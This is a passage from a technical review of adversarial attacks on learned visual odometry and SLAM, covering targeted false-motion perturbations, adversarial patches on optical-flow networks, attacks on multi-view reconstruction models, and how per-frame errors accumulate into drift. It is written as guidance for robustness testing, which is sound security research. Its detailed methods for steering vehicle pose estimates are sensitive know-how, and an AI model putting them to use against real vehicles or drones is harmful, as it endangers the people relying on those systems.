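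At strength 16, the translation error over a single step (the relative pose error, RPE) rose to 2.5 times its clean value on sequence 09 and 3.19 times on sequence 10. The rotation error rose to 3.11 and 3.29 times its clean value. These increases are modest for the strongest setting in the test, and a likely reason is that the attack maximised the training loss, which doesn't measure pose error. That loss also rises when the depth map gets worse, or when the two frames receive different noise and their colours no longer match, and neither has to change the estimated pose. A tester who knows the true motion can maximise the pose error directly.

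### Three false motions

In the targeted attacks, Chawla and colleagues derived a false pose for each pair of frames from the network's output on the unaltered frames. The first attack reverses only the yaw, the turn to the left or right. The second reverses the forward translation, so that the car appears to move backwards. The third inverts the whole relative pose, giving the pose a correct estimator would return for the same two frames in the opposite order.

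The losses come from the transformation that separates the estimate $T$ from the false target $T^{\text{tgt}}$:

$$T^{\text{rel}} = T^{-1}\,T^{\text{tgt}}, \qquad r_{\text{err}} = \cos^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{trace}(R^{\text{rel}})-1}{2}\right), \qquad t_{\text{err}} = \big\|t^{\text{rel}}\big\|$$

Both $r_{\text{err}}$ and $t_{\text{err}}$ are distances to the target. If the car turns one degree to the left, the target is one degree to the right and $r_{\text{err}}$ starts at two degrees. If it drives one metre forward, the target is one metre back and $t_{\text{err}}$ starts at two metres. The yaw attack uses $r_{\text{err}}$, the backward attack uses $t_{\text{err}}$, and the inversion uses their sum. The search has to reduce these distances, but the update rule printed in the paper increases its loss, which suits only the untargeted attack. Anyone repeating the work should check the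 sign in the published code.

The table gives the errors as multiples of the clean run's error.

| Attack | Strength | Rotation error, 09 | Rotation error, 10 | Translation error, 09 | Translation error, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the yaw | 1 | 5.07 | 4.74 | 1.22 | 2.36 |
| | 2 | 9.72 | 9.37 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| | 4 | 18.46 | 17.83 | 4.83 | 5.75 |
| Move backwards | 1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
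| | 2 | 2.12 | 1.94 | 1.16 | 1.62 |
| | 4 | 3.65 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 2.30 |
| Invert the pose | 1 | 2.56 | 2.29 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| | 2 | 4.63 | 4.18 | 1.20 | 2.17 |
| | 4 | 8.35 | 7.75 | 1.51 | 3.07 |

With a change of one brightness level per pixel, the yaw attack caused a larger rotation error than the untargeted attack did at strength 16. The searches used only two PGD steps at strength 1 and five at strength 4, so a longer search might cause larger errors.

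The yaw attack put loops into the estimated trajectory even at strength 1. If the network had returned the reversed yaw at every step, the trajectory would be close to a mirror image of the clean one, with no new loops, so the estimates must often have missed that target. They may have overshot it, because PGD takes a full step however little distance is left. Chawla and colleagues report the error relative to the true motion but not the remaining distance to the target, so the table shows how much damage an attacker can do but not how precisely an attacker can steer the estimate.

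Each attack also damaged the part of the pose it did not target. The backward attack even raised the rotation error by a larger factor than the translation error. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network has learned features that tie rotation and translation together. This may be right, but $t_{\text{err}}$ does not depend on the estimated rotation, nor $r_{\text{err}}$ on the estimated translation, so neither search discourages side effects. Repeating the attack with a penalty on changes to the other part would show whether an attacker can falsify one alone.

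The translation errors reported under the yaw attack may also be an artifact of scaling. SC-Depth has no absolute scale, so its output has to be multiplied by a fitted factor to get metres, and the paper doesn't include the fitting method. If a new factor was fitted to each attacked trajectory, a trajectory that curls into loops would get the wrong factor, and every step would then show a translation error even if the network's translations had not changed. Fitting the factor on the clean run and reusing it for the attacked runs would avoid this problem.

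### Why yaw is easier to reverse than forward motion

At strength 4, the yaw attack multiplied the rotation error by about 18, while the backward attack little more than doubled the translation error. These multiples are not directly comparable because the clean errors are in different units, but the absolute values also suggest that the backward attack had a limited effect. The plotted results imply a clean translation error of at most about 0.1 metres per step, so the error under the backward attack was at most about a quarter of a metre. On sequence 10, the car travels more than 600 metres in 1,201 frames, which is over half a metre per frame. An estimator that reported no motion would be wrong by more than half a metre per frame, and one that reported the motion in reverse would be wrong by more than a metre. On average, then, the network kept reporting forward motion under the attack.

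Chawla and colleagues did not test why. Part of the reason is probably the size of the change. On most stretches of road the yaw is close to zero, so a small error can flip its sign, whereas a reversed translation differs from the true one by twice the distance the car moved between frames. The image motion also differs. A small yaw shifts the whole image sideways by nearly the same amount, while driving forward moves image points outwards from the direction of travel, near ones faster than distant ones. To reverse the translation, a perturbation would have to make this expansion look like a contraction.

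The driving footage could also play a part, since cars in it turn both ways but rarely reverse. This explanation fits the earlier finding that some pose networks output steady forward motion even for shuffled or duplicated frames. A simple check is to give the network unaltered frame pairs in reverse order. If it then outputs backward motion, it can produce that output, and its resistance to the attack more likely comes from the images.

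### Depth estimates and other pose networks

Chawla and colleagues next gave the depth network the frames they had altered to mislead the pose network. At strength 4, the depth error rose by only 3 to 4 per cent. In the reverse test, frames altered to make the depth network output a mirrored or upside-down depth map raised the pose errors by at most 4 per cent. Chawla and colleagues infer that access to one network does not endanger the other. This holds for an attacker who targets only one network, but an attacker with access to both can optimize a single objective that covers both, and the targeted tests did not include that case.

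To test transfer, they ran two other pose networks on frames altered for SC-Depth at strength 4. G2S has a convolutional design similar to SC-Depth's but learns its scale from GPS data. MT-SfMLearner is a transformer, a heavier design that uses attention to relate distant parts of the image to each other. The untargeted perturbations did not transfer to either network. The targeted ones increased the drift of both but left the shape of the trajectories recognisable. The paper plots these results but gives no error figures.

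The untargeted perturbations had the same strength limit, so they serve as a rough control showing that not just any noise of that size causes the added drift. But all three networks learn depth and pose together from driving video, so the result doesn't show that the perturbations would transfer to other kinds of estimators.

### Every frame belongs to two pairs

The pose network takes two stacked frames as input, and Chawla and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each stack. Every frame in a video except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so it received two different perturbations. Sequence 09 has 1,591 frames, which form 1,590 pairs and therefore 3,180 altered images. These images do not form a video, and no object in the scene could have produced them. To use them, an attacker would need access to the software after it has paired the frames.

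An attacker who alters the camera's image stream has to settle on one perturbation $\xi_t$ for each frame:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(I_t+\xi_t,\ I_{t+1}+\xi_{t+1}\big), \qquad \|\xi_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $I_t$ is the frame and $\mathcal{L}$ the distance to the false pose. This leaves about half as many pixel values to choose, and nearly every frame has to serve two targets at once. During a live drive the attacker must also pass on each frame before the next one exists. The errors would probably be smaller than those in the table, but the paper gives no basis for estimating by how much. A patch in the scene faces a stricter limit still, since one pattern has to work in every frame.

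### Models that take many images at once

Newer research often takes camera poses from large networks that reconstruct the whole scene. DUSt3R takes two images and returns a 3D point for every pixel of both, in the coordinates of the first camera. A separate alignment step then merges the results from many pairs and computes the poses. MASt3R adds dense matching between the images. *VGGT* (2025) takes one to hundreds of images and returns camera parameters, depth maps and 3D points in a single pass.

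Several systems build odometry or SLAM on these models. *VGGT-SLAM* (2025) applies VGGT to short groups of frames and joins the partial maps. *FFVO* (2026) keeps most of a related model, $\pi^3$, unchanged and trains only a new pose stage for long drives. According to *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026), models in this family output a confidence for each pixel's geometry but no uncertainty for the camera poses, so a vehicle would get no direct warning of a bad pose.

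As of October 2026, no published work appears to test an optimised attack on MASt3R-SLAM, VGGT-SLAM or FFVO, or to measure how far such a model's trajectory drifts under attack. The available evidence concerns the underlying models and small sets of still images.

In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) printed a disc to lie under an object on a table. The disc has twelve identical segments, so its pattern repeats every 30 degrees. They optimised the segment using DUSt3R and rendered scenes so that cameras in different places would seem to face the same way. They then photographed 24 objects with five cameras spaced around the printed disc.

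On an ordinary tabletop texture, DUSt3R estimated the relative rotation to within 15 degrees for all pairs of cameras. The share fell to 32 per cent when the disc repeated that texture twelve times, and to zero when it repeated the optimised segment instead. For MASt3R, which was not used in the optimisation, the corresponding shares were 99, 45 and 6 per cent. For four other pose models, the share was between 57 and 79 per cent on the ordinary texture and between 6 and 20 per cent on the optimised disc.

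Much of this damage comes from the symmetry, not the optimisation. If such a disc fills most of the picture, twelve camera positions explain the picture about equally well, so the problem is as much an ambiguity in the scene as a weakness of the network. In the simulated tests, DUSt3R placed 31 per cent of pairs within 15 degrees when a plain ceramic-tile texture was repeated twelve times, compared with 22 per cent for the optimised segment. Optimisation also has an effect without the symmetry, as an optimised texture that lacked it left 59 per cent of pairs within 15 degrees, compared with 97 per cent for the tabletop. A test of this attack therefore needs an unoptimised symmetric disc as a control.

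The supplement to *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) explains why the attack concentrates on yaw. When a camera circles the disc at the same height and distance, the disc's outline hardly changes, so the texture can hide the movement. Changing the distance or pitch alters the outline's size or shape, which no texture can hide. This resembles the result for SC-Depth, although yaw here means the camera's path around an object rather than a car's rotation about its own axis.

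The cameras around the table were also far apart. A camera moves around an object by far less than 30 degrees between two video frames, so a matcher that searches near a point's last position would usually find the right segment. The disc may therefore do much less harm to odometry than to sparse photographs.

In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) altered the image data instead. They trained a second network to produce a faint perturbation for each image in a set that would pull all the points VGGT reconstructs towards the origin of the coordinate system. The training objective did not include camera poses, yet the poses and depth maps also became worse. They attribute this to the backbone, the shared part of the network from which VGGT computes all its outputs. SC-Depth uses separate networks for depth and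 pose, so a tester cannot assume that the separation found there also holds for the newer models.

They compared the attacks by Chamfer distance, which measures the gap between the point clouds with and without the attack. For sets of eight photographs of everyday objects, it was 2.01 with their generator and 1.96 with 20 steps of ordinary PGD. Random noise and a single fixed perturbation for all images each gave 0.67. The generator's main advantage is therefore speed, which could matter for an attack on a live stream. It takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per set, while PGD takes 25 seconds or more.

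Song and colleagues report the pose error only in a plot, averaged over 100 scenes. Part of that error could be a change of scale, if the camera positions shrink along with the points. That part would disappear in evaluations such as *FFVO*'s, which rescale the estimated trajectory to fit the true one.

Evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks that turn a few photographs into a scene that software can render from new viewpoints, including one network that needs no camera poses as input. Small perturbations ruined the rendered pictures, but those made for one model barely affected another. This is only indirect evidence about poses, because the study measured picture quality. The printed disc of Ding and colleagues did transfer, which is plausible if much of its effect comes from an ambiguity common to all models.

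Systems that reuse a public model may be vulnerable even where attacks transfer poorly between models. FFVO contains unchanged parts of $\pi^3$, so an attacker with the weights of $\pi^3$ could optimise a perturbation against those parts without access to FFVO. The framework of Hefny and colleagues would suit a test of this, because it applies each disturbance to a whole dataset before any SLAM system runs on it. A tester could store one altered version of every frame and run several systems on the same files, so each frame would have the same pixels in every pair or group that contains it, as in a real video.

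## Testing odometry built on optical flow

SC-Depth predicts six pose parameters directly from two frames, so a tester has no intermediate result to inspect. Systems built on optical flow first compute how each pixel moves between frames, then derive the pose from these displacements. A tester can therefore measure an attack's effect on both the flow and the pose, and camera geometry relates the two.

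### How camera motion produces flow

Teed and Deng compute the flow that a given motion should produce by placing each pixel in 3D at its estimated depth, applying the relative pose and projecting the point into the other frame:

$$p_{ij} = \Pi\big(G_{ij} \circ \Pi^{-1}(p_i, d_i)\big)$$

$\Pi$ is the projection onto the image, $G_{ij}$ the relative pose and $d_i$ the inverse of the depth. The flow is the difference between $p_{ij}$ and $p_i$. For the small motion between two video frames, it is approximately

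$$u = \frac{x\,t_z - f\,t_x}{Z} + \omega_x\frac{xy}{f} - \omega_y\Big(f + \frac{x^2}{f}\Big) + \omega_z\,y$$

$$v = \frac{y\,t_z - f\,t_y}{Z} + \omega_x\Big(f + \frac{y^2}{f}\Big) - \omega_y\frac{xy}{f} - \omega_z\,x$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the shifts to the right and downwards, $x$ and $y$ the pixel's position relative to the image centre, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $Z$ the depth. The camera moves by $t_x$ to the right, $t_y$ downwards and $t_z$ forwards, and $\omega_y$ is its yaw.

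Depth affects only the part of the optical flow caused by translation. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one degree of yaw shifts the centre of the image by 12 pixels, however far away the scene is. A sideways step of 10 centimetres shifts a point 10 metres away by 7 pixels and a point 100 metres away by 0.7 pixels.

For a given direction of travel, changing a point's depth changes the length of the translational part of its flow but not the line it lies on. When depth is unknown, a flow error along this line can therefore be attributed to a nearer or farther point. Only the component of the error perpendicular to the line is inconsistent with the true pose.

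### From wrong flow to a wrong turn

For distant points near the image centre, the equations reduce to $u \approx -f\omega_y$. A plain least-squares fit then takes the average of all horizontal shifts and divides it by the focal length. If a share $a$ of the vectors is wrong by $e$ pixels in the same direction, the yaw error is

$$|\Delta\omega_y| = \frac{a\,|e|}{f} = \frac{0.1 \times 6}{700} \approx 0.00086\ \text{radians} \approx 0.05^\circ$$

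for a patch that covers 10 per cent of the vectors and shifts them by 6 pixels. An error of this size would be hard to notice in one frame, but it can recur in the next.

With all six motion parameters and known depths, the same calculation becomes

$$\Delta m = (A^\top W A)^{-1} A^\top W\, e$$

where $A$ holds the factors that multiply each parameter in the flow equations, $W$ the weights of the vectors and $e$ their errors. A tester can use it to predict the effect of a patch at any place in the image. For example, the factor for yaw is 700 at the centre but about 1,200 at a point 600 pixels to the side, so the same error counts for more in the yaw fit near the edge.

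When the scene is far away, the estimated direction of travel is more sensitive to flow errors than the yaw. In the rendered flights of Nemcovsky and colleagues, the drone moved about 17 centimetres per frame towards a board 50 metres away, with a focal length of 381 pixels. If the system attributes an average sideways flow error of 0.3 pixels to sideways movement, it adds about 4 centimetres of such movement per frame, which turns the estimated direction of travel by about 13 degrees. Nearby objects would reduce this error somewhat, because their flow would not fit the added movement.

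A median is far less sensitive to wrong vectors than an average. Suppose each vector gives its own yaw value, and the tenth that are wrong all lie at one end of the range. The median then moves to the 56th percentile of the correct values. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of half a pixel, the median shifts by 0.07 pixels, compared with 0.6 for the average.

RANSAC rejects the patch altogether if its threshold is below 6 pixels. Even if each sample needs five matches, six draws give a 99 per cent chance of at least one sample without a wrong match, and nine times as many matches support the true motion as the false one. But with a threshold of one pixel, vectors that a patch shifts by slightly less than a pixel still count as support and bias the final fit by up to 0.008 degrees.

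The median and RANSAC both fail when the patch supplies most of the usable matches. If the patch covers 10 per cent of the image, another 8 per cent has texture, and the rest is sky and blank walls, the patch provides 56 per cent of the matches. Both methods then follow the patch, and the yaw error rises to 6/700 radians, or about half a degree.

Robust fits also fail when the flow errors cover most of the image and agree with a possible camera motion. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) showed that an attacker with the images and the network's weights can make a flow network output almost any chosen flow field. They changed pixels by about 2 per cent of their range and produced several chosen fields, including one in the shape of the number 42. An attacker could instead choose the field that a false turn would produce.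 Almost every vector would then support that turn, so a robust fit would reject few of them. Schrodi and colleagues did not test an odometry system, so the effect on odometry is inferred from the geometry and has not been measured. They found no severe effect when they used one faint perturbation for all images, so this attack needs access to the image stream.

### How far the damage spreads in the flow

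The 10 per cent in the example assumes that the flow is wrong only under the patch. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) found in *Attacking Optical Flow* that whether this is true depends on the network. They pasted optimised patches into KITTI driving images and measured the end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and the true flow vector. One patch, covering about 1 per cent of the image or less, raised the error of FlowNetC, a 2015 network, from 14.6 to 86.1 pixels. The error was still 80.7 pixels when they excluded the area under the patch, and in some images the patch disturbed the flow in half the picture. RANSAC would be unreliable on such a flow field, because the wrong vectors could be the majority.

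The same patch had almost no effect on the flow error of PWC-Net, the flow network in TartanVO (11.03 pixels without the patch and 11.01 with it). The errors of two classical flow methods changed by 3 per cent or less.

Schrodi and colleagues traced FlowNetC's weakness to the aperture problem, in which a repetitive pattern seen through a small opening fits several displacements equally well. FlowNetC compares image features that each cover only 31 by 31 pixels. Inside a patch of repeated shapes, these features match at many displacements, and later layers spread this ambiguity to the surrounding area. The features compared in PWC-Net cover regions 631 pixels across, and those in RAFT, the 2020 flow network that DROID-SLAM builds on, cover 106, so they usually include some of the scene around the patch.

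Two experiments support this explanation. A handmade striped patch raised FlowNetC's worst-case error to 46 pixels, compared with 53 for an optimised patch of the same size. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced RAFT's feature extractor with FlowNetC's, RAFT's worst-case error under the striped patch rose from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels.

The patch's location matters for the stronger networks too. With the striped patch covering 2 per cent of the image, RAFT's error was 5.5 pixels at the median location and 8.7 at the worst, compared with 5.9 without a patch. PWC-Net's error was 12.0 pixels at the median location and 16.9 at the worst, compared with 12.6 without a patch. A tester who tries only one location could easily conclude that the patch has no effect. Schrodi and colleagues moved the patch across the image in steps of 25 pixels, and an odometry test can do the same.

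They also found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from the training images. With the right scaling, FlowNet2's worst-case error under a mid-sized patch fell from 27.6 to 12.4 pixels, little more than its clean error of 10.1, but FlowNetC remained vulnerable. The same mistake in an odometry test would make an attack look much stronger than it is.

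However, low end-point error does not guarantee a good pose. In most of these tests, the patch stayed at the same place in both frames, and zero flow there counted as correct. For odometry, a region with zero flow is false evidence that the camera stood still. If the surrounding scene shifts by 6 pixels and the patch covers 10 per cent of the vectors, a plain least-squares fit still has the same 0.05-degree error as before, even though the end-point error is zero.

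The end-point error also leaves out direction. The largest patch that Ranjan and colleagues optimised against PWC-Net raised its average error by 1.5 pixels. Errors pointing in all directions would largely cancel in a yaw estimate, but if they all pointed to the same side, they would shift the estimate by 0.12 degrees per frame at a focal length of 700 pixels. Testers should therefore record the signed average of the flow error, or fit a pose to the flow directly.

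Research from 2025 and 2026 adds little on patches. *RobustSpring* (2025) measures how ordinary image corruptions affect flow networks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tests a defence against a ten-step PGD attack on the first frame of each pair. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrared lights on a moving plate disrupted flow estimates in a small laboratory set-up. The lights change brightness between frames, which a printed patch cannot do by itself, and the newest flow network the paper describes is RAFT. These experiments measure flow, not camera poses, so it remains open how an odometry system with a more recent flow network would respond to a patch.

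### Flow into a pose network

Nemcovsky and colleagues raised TartanVO's position error with patches, even though its flow network is among the more robust ones. They optimised the patches through both the flow and pose networks, so the patches could have caused small flow errors that have a large effect on the pose, or exploited the pose network itself. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

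According to Wang and colleagues, the pose network receives a flow field of 160 by 112 vectors. After several convolutional layers, it flattens the result into one list of numbers, from which separate layers compute translation and rotation. The pose network may have learned to discount some unusual regions, but it has no explicit weight for each region that it could lower when the flow there looks wrong.

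A weight for how far to trust each flow vector could be applied between the flow network and the pose network. *Attenuation-Aware Weighted Optical Flow with Medium Transmission Map for Learning-based Visual Odometry* (2024) does this for underwater cameras, using an estimate of how much light reaches the camera from each part of the scene. This estimate would probably not help against a nearby adversarial patch in clear water, because the camera sees the patch well. Simply multiplying the flow by the weight would also shrink the vectors in a distrusted region towards zero, which looks like a lack of motion. The pose network would need the weights as an additional input and would have to be trained to use them.

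### Flow into a geometric solver

Zhan, Weerasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Odometry Revisited*, keep the learned flow but compute the pose by geometry. Their system, DF-VO, offers two places where a bad region can lose its influence. It first estimates the flow in both directions and measures how far the two results disagree:

$$c = \big| -F_{\text{forward}} - F_{\text{backward}} \big|$$

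A correct match leads from the first frame to the second and back to the same pixel, so $c$ is close to zero. DF-VO keeps the $N$ matches with the lowest $c$ and uses them to estimate the essential matrix with RANSAC.

The first filter removes matches whose forward and backward flow disagree, but a patch can produce wrong flow that agrees in both directions. A sticker on the windscreen, for example, has zero flow both ways, so its matches get a perfect score. If $N$, the number of matches selected, is smaller than the number of pixels under the patch, the patch could in principle supply every selected match, leaving RANSAC no correct ones to find. Taking the best matches from each cell of a grid would limit the patch's share of the matches to about its share of the image.

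DF-VO also depends on the length of the flow vectors, because it uses the essential matrix only if the selected matches have moved by more than 5 pixels on average. For smaller movements that solution becomes unstable, so DF-VO computes the pose from the flow and the output of a depth network instead, although Zhan and colleagues consider such depth estimates too inaccurate for precise poses. A patch with zero flow that supplies most of the selected matches could trigger this switch even while the vehicle is moving fast.

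A match that is wrong only along its epipolar line still satisfies the essential matrix, so it passes RANSAC and the system triangulates the point at a false depth. DF-VO finds the length of the translation by comparing triangulated depths with those from the depth network, so many such matches could distort the length while the direction stays correct. Zhan and colleagues also run this comparison inside a RANSAC loop, so a small patch should not be enough to distort the length.

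*RAUM-VO* (2022) suggests that repeated RANSAC runs and sampling from dense flow may give DF-VO a decisive advantage in accuracy. In its own comparison, it randomly draws 20 per cent of the matches ten times and keeps the essential matrix with the most support. This protects against unlucky draws but does little against an adversarial patch that corrupts the matches in one region, because each draw contains about the same share of matches from the patch as the whole set.

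### Repeated matching with learned confidence

DROID-SLAM and DPVO give each match a learned confidence. If the vectors under the patch have weight $w_p$ and all others $w_r$, the yaw error in the earlier example becomes

$$|\Delta\omega_y| = \frac{a\,w_p}{a\,w_p + (1-a)\,w_r}\cdot\frac{|e|}{f}$$

Confidence weighting can make the result better or worse than treating all vectors alike. With equal weights, the error is again 0.05 degrees. If the network gives the patch a tenth of the weight of its surroundings, the error falls to 0.005 degrees. If the patch is sharp but the scene is dark or blurred, and the surroundings get a tenth of the patch's weight, the error rises to 0.26 degrees.

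The network receives some information that can help it recognise a bad region. After each bundle adjustment, Teed and Deng feed the remaining disagreement between matches and poses back into the network, so it can lower the confidence of matches that do not fit the rest. They also give it an average over the whole image, because large moving objects can cause wrong matches.

Bundle adjustment provides a further check. It can fit an error along a pixel's epipolar line by changing the point's depth, but it must use the same depth in every frame that contains the point. To pass this check, a patch would need to cause errors that fit either one false depth over several frames or a false motion.

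DROID-SLAM may still assign high confidence to an optimised pattern. Teed and Deng trained the network entirely on synthetic video, penalising errors in pose and flow but not in confidence. Because gradients pass through the bundle adjustment, a white-box attacker can search for a pattern that shifts the matches while keeping their confidence high. *Evaluating Visual Odometry Methods for Autonomous Driving in Rain* (2023) notes that high confidence in poor matches causes pose errors in DROID-SLAM, and that the system does not detect when tracking has failed.

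*Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) provides the best evidence on what the confidence weights contribute. It replaces the matching in ORB-SLAM3 with the flow network of DROID-SLAM and tests this version with and without the weights. On simulated recordings, the weights reduced the average position error from 0.48 to 0.34 metres. In a scene with dense, repetitive vegetation, where the network's confidence dropped, the error fell from 0.98 to 0.45 metres. In an underwater scene with moving fish and plants, it fell from 1.79 to 1.20 metres. On ten recordings from a racing drone, the version without the weights lost track on five, while the version with them completed all ten, though two of these ended early because of missing frames.

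The drop in confidence on repetitive vegetation is encouraging, because repetition also caused FlowNetC's weakness. But the vegetation was not optimised to keep confidence high, as an adversarial pattern could be. The weights also did not help everywhere. In one outdoor drone recording, the error was 0.31 metres without them and 0.78 metres with them. The version with confidence also discarded some matches below a confidence of 0.3, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting. Both versions kept ORB-SLAM3's outlier tests, which would give an attacked system a second defence that DROID-SLAM lacks.

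*SCOUT-SLAM* (2026) adds a second weight to a tracker of the DROID type, mainly to reduce the influence of moving objects:

$$w_i = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{1}{u_i^2},\ \epsilon,\ 1\right)$$

where $u_i$ is a separately estimated uncertainty and the clamp keeps the result between $\epsilon$ and 1. Because of the upper limit, this weight can reduce a pixel's influence but never raise it above what the original confidence allows. The lower limit means that no pixel loses its influence completely. An attacker would have to mislead both estimates to give a patch full weight, which is probably harder, but an attack that covers both in one objective would be the proper test.

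DPVO places its cut-outs at random, 96 per frame by default. A patch covering 10 per cent of the image contains nine or ten of them on average, but 15 or more in about one frame in twenty. The same recording can therefore give different errors in different runs, so a tester has to repeat the runs both with and without the patch.

Teed and colleagues found that tracking image cut-outs was more robust than using dense flow, but Zhang and colleagues expect cut-out tracking to be less stable under motion blur or with many moving objects. In *Salient Sparse Visual Odometry*, Chen and colleagues choose distinctive image points instead of random ones. They take the best point from each cell of a grid, which limits how many points can fall on an adversarial patch, but then keep only the highest-scoring points overall. In a plain scene, this last step would favour a high-contrast patch.

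### Finding the weak link

TartanVO is the only system for which the effect of an adversarial patch on the estimated pose has been measured. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* lists the patch attack on TartanVO and the PGD attack on pose networks as the earlier attacks related to odometry. No published study appears to have optimised a patch through DF-VO, DROID-SLAM or DPVO and measured the resulting trajectory.

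| Link | TartanVO | DF-VO | DROID-SLAM and DPVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From patch to flow | Measured on PWC-Net alone | Inferred from other flow networks | Measured on RAFT, a related network |
| From wrong flow to pose | Not measured separately | Inferred from the geometry | Inferred; effect of confidence measured in ORB-SLAM3 without an attack |
| From patch to pose | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |

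A tester can fill in the middle row for TartanVO with stored flow fields. The tester runs the flow network on the same frames with and without the patch, then builds two mixed fields. The first has attacked flow under the patch and clean flow everywhere else, and the second has clean flow under the patch and attacked flow everywhere else. If the first field reproduces most of the pose error, the damage comes from the patch region, and if the second does, it comes from flow errors that have spread beyond the patch. Schrodi and colleagues swapped features inside FlowNetC in a similar way. Replacing attacked features with clean ones after the matching layer cut the flow error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, while replacing them in the branch that bypasses this layer brought no improvement.

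Testers can also pass the complete attacked flow to a geometric solver with RANSAC. If the solver's pose stays close to its clean result while TartanVO's does not, the pose network is the vulnerable component, and a more robust flow network alone may not remove the error.

DROID-SLAM recomputes its matches after every adjustment, so replacing one stored flow field is not enough. Changing the confidence weights is easier. The tester can run the whole system on the attacked frames three times, with the learned confidence, with equal confidence for all pixels, and with zero confidence under the patch. The last run shows how well the system could perform if it rejected the patch region perfectly. If the learned confidence performs nearly as well, it is an effective safeguard against that patch. If it performs worse than equal confidence, the learned weights are helping the attack, and the tester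 should check the confidence map before attributing the error to the flow.

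## Measuring how errors per frame become drift

In the optical-flow example, a patch covering a tenth of the image shifted the estimated yaw by about 0.05 degrees per frame. The resulting drift depends on how many frames the patch affects, whether the errors are in the same direction, and how far the vehicle travels afterwards.

### Why an early rotation error moves every later position

The trajectory is a product of relative poses. Multiplied out, it gives the position after $N$ frames:

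$$p_N = q_1 + R_1 q_2 + R_1R_2\,q_3 + \dots + R_1R_2\cdots R_{N-1}\,q_N$$

Here $q_k$ is the translation of step $k$, measured in the camera's own axes at the start of that step, and $R_k$ is the rotation during it. An error in $q_3$ affects one term, so it shifts all later positions by the same amount. An error in $R_3$ affects every term from the fourth onwards and swings the rest of the path around the point where it occurred. If the rotation is wrong by an angle $\varepsilon$ (in radians), a later position at a straight-line distance $D$ from that point moves by

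$$2D\sin(\varepsilon/2) \approx D\,\varepsilon$$

A rotation error of one degree displaces the estimate by 1.7 metres after 100 metres of straight road and by 8.7 metres after 500, even if every other step is perfect. On a route that returns to the point of the error, the displacement shrinks to zero. A tester who compares only the start and finish of a round trip can therefore miss a rotation error near the start.

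### Three growth laws

On a straight road with steps of length $s$ and small yaw errors $\varepsilon_k$, the sideways error is

$$y_N \approx s\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k)\,\varepsilon_k$$

so each yaw error counts in proportion to the distance still to come. Three simple cases follow:

$$\text{translation bias } b:\; N b \qquad \text{yaw bias } \varepsilon:\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,\varepsilon N^2 \qquad \text{random yaw error } \sigma:\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,s\,\sigma N^{3/2}$$

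A translation bias adds the same amount to the position error at every step. A constant yaw bias makes the heading error grow with every frame, and the position error is the sum of these growing errors. The third case assumes independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Their variances add with weights $(N-k)^2$, which sum to about $N^3/3$, and the typical position error is the square root of the total variance.

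Over 200 frames spaced 1 metre apart, a yaw bias of 0.05 degrees per frame produces a heading error of 10 degrees and a sideways position error of about 17.5 metres. Random yaw errors of the same size typically produce a heading error of 0.7 degrees and a sideways error of about 1.4 metres. Over 400 frames, the sideways error grows to about 70 metres for the bias and 4 metres for the random errors.

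Once the patch is out of sight, the heading error of 10 degrees remains, and the estimate moves about 17 metres further off for every 100 metres travelled. In a short encounter, most of the error builds up during this later period. A patch that causes the same bias for only 40 frames leaves a heading error of 2 degrees and a sideways error of 0.7 metres, but the sideways error grows to 6.3 metres after another 160 metres without any attack. Nemcovsky and colleagues used rendered flights and drone recordings that ended before this later growth could begin.

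Real errors mix bias and noise, and over a long enough route the bias dominates. It overtakes the noise after about

$$N \approx \frac{4}{3}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

frames, which is 133 frames for a bias one tenth the size of the noise. Errors may also persist for a while and then change. If each random yaw error lasts for ten frames before a new one replaces it, the typical position error is about $\sqrt{10}$ times larger, or 4.5 metres in the example. This case is relevant to patches, which look much the same from one frame to the next.

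Olson, Matthies and colleagues derived the law for random errors long ago in *Robust Stereo Ego-motion for Long Distance Navigation*, for the stereo cameras of a prototype Mars rover, and found the same faster-than-linear growth in simulation. The growth became linear when a simulated sensor periodically corrected the heading. Tracking the same landmarks over several frames cut the navigation error by 27.7 per cent, because successive errors then partly cancel and produce less drift than independent errors would.

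A simulation in *ERA* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects indoors, shows how slowly random heading errors accumulate. After every action, the simulation added an independent random rotation error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and never corrected it. By the end of an episode, the heading was off by 1.2 degrees on average, the error that the square-root law predicts after about 225 actions. A constant bias of 0.1 degrees per action would have turned the heading by more than 22 degrees over that many actions.

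A single run is too irregular to show how error grows with distance. In *Modeling of Unbounded Long-Range Drift in Visual Odometry*, Jiang, Klette and Wang (2015) found that repeated runs of one method on the same data ended with very different errors, because later errors sometimes cancel earlier ones and reduce the drift. They simulated feature matches with random errors and fitted the drift of two classical methods to a power of the distance. The exponents ranged from 0.98 to 1.64, so an exponent above 1.5 does not prove a bias. On the route from a real drive, the more accurate method had the higher exponent, 1.64 against 1.23.

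Averaging the signed yaw error per frame tests for bias more directly. With 200 independent errors of 0.05 degrees, random variation alone would move this average by only about 0.0035 degrees, so a bias of 0.05 degrees is easy to detect.

### Three metrics

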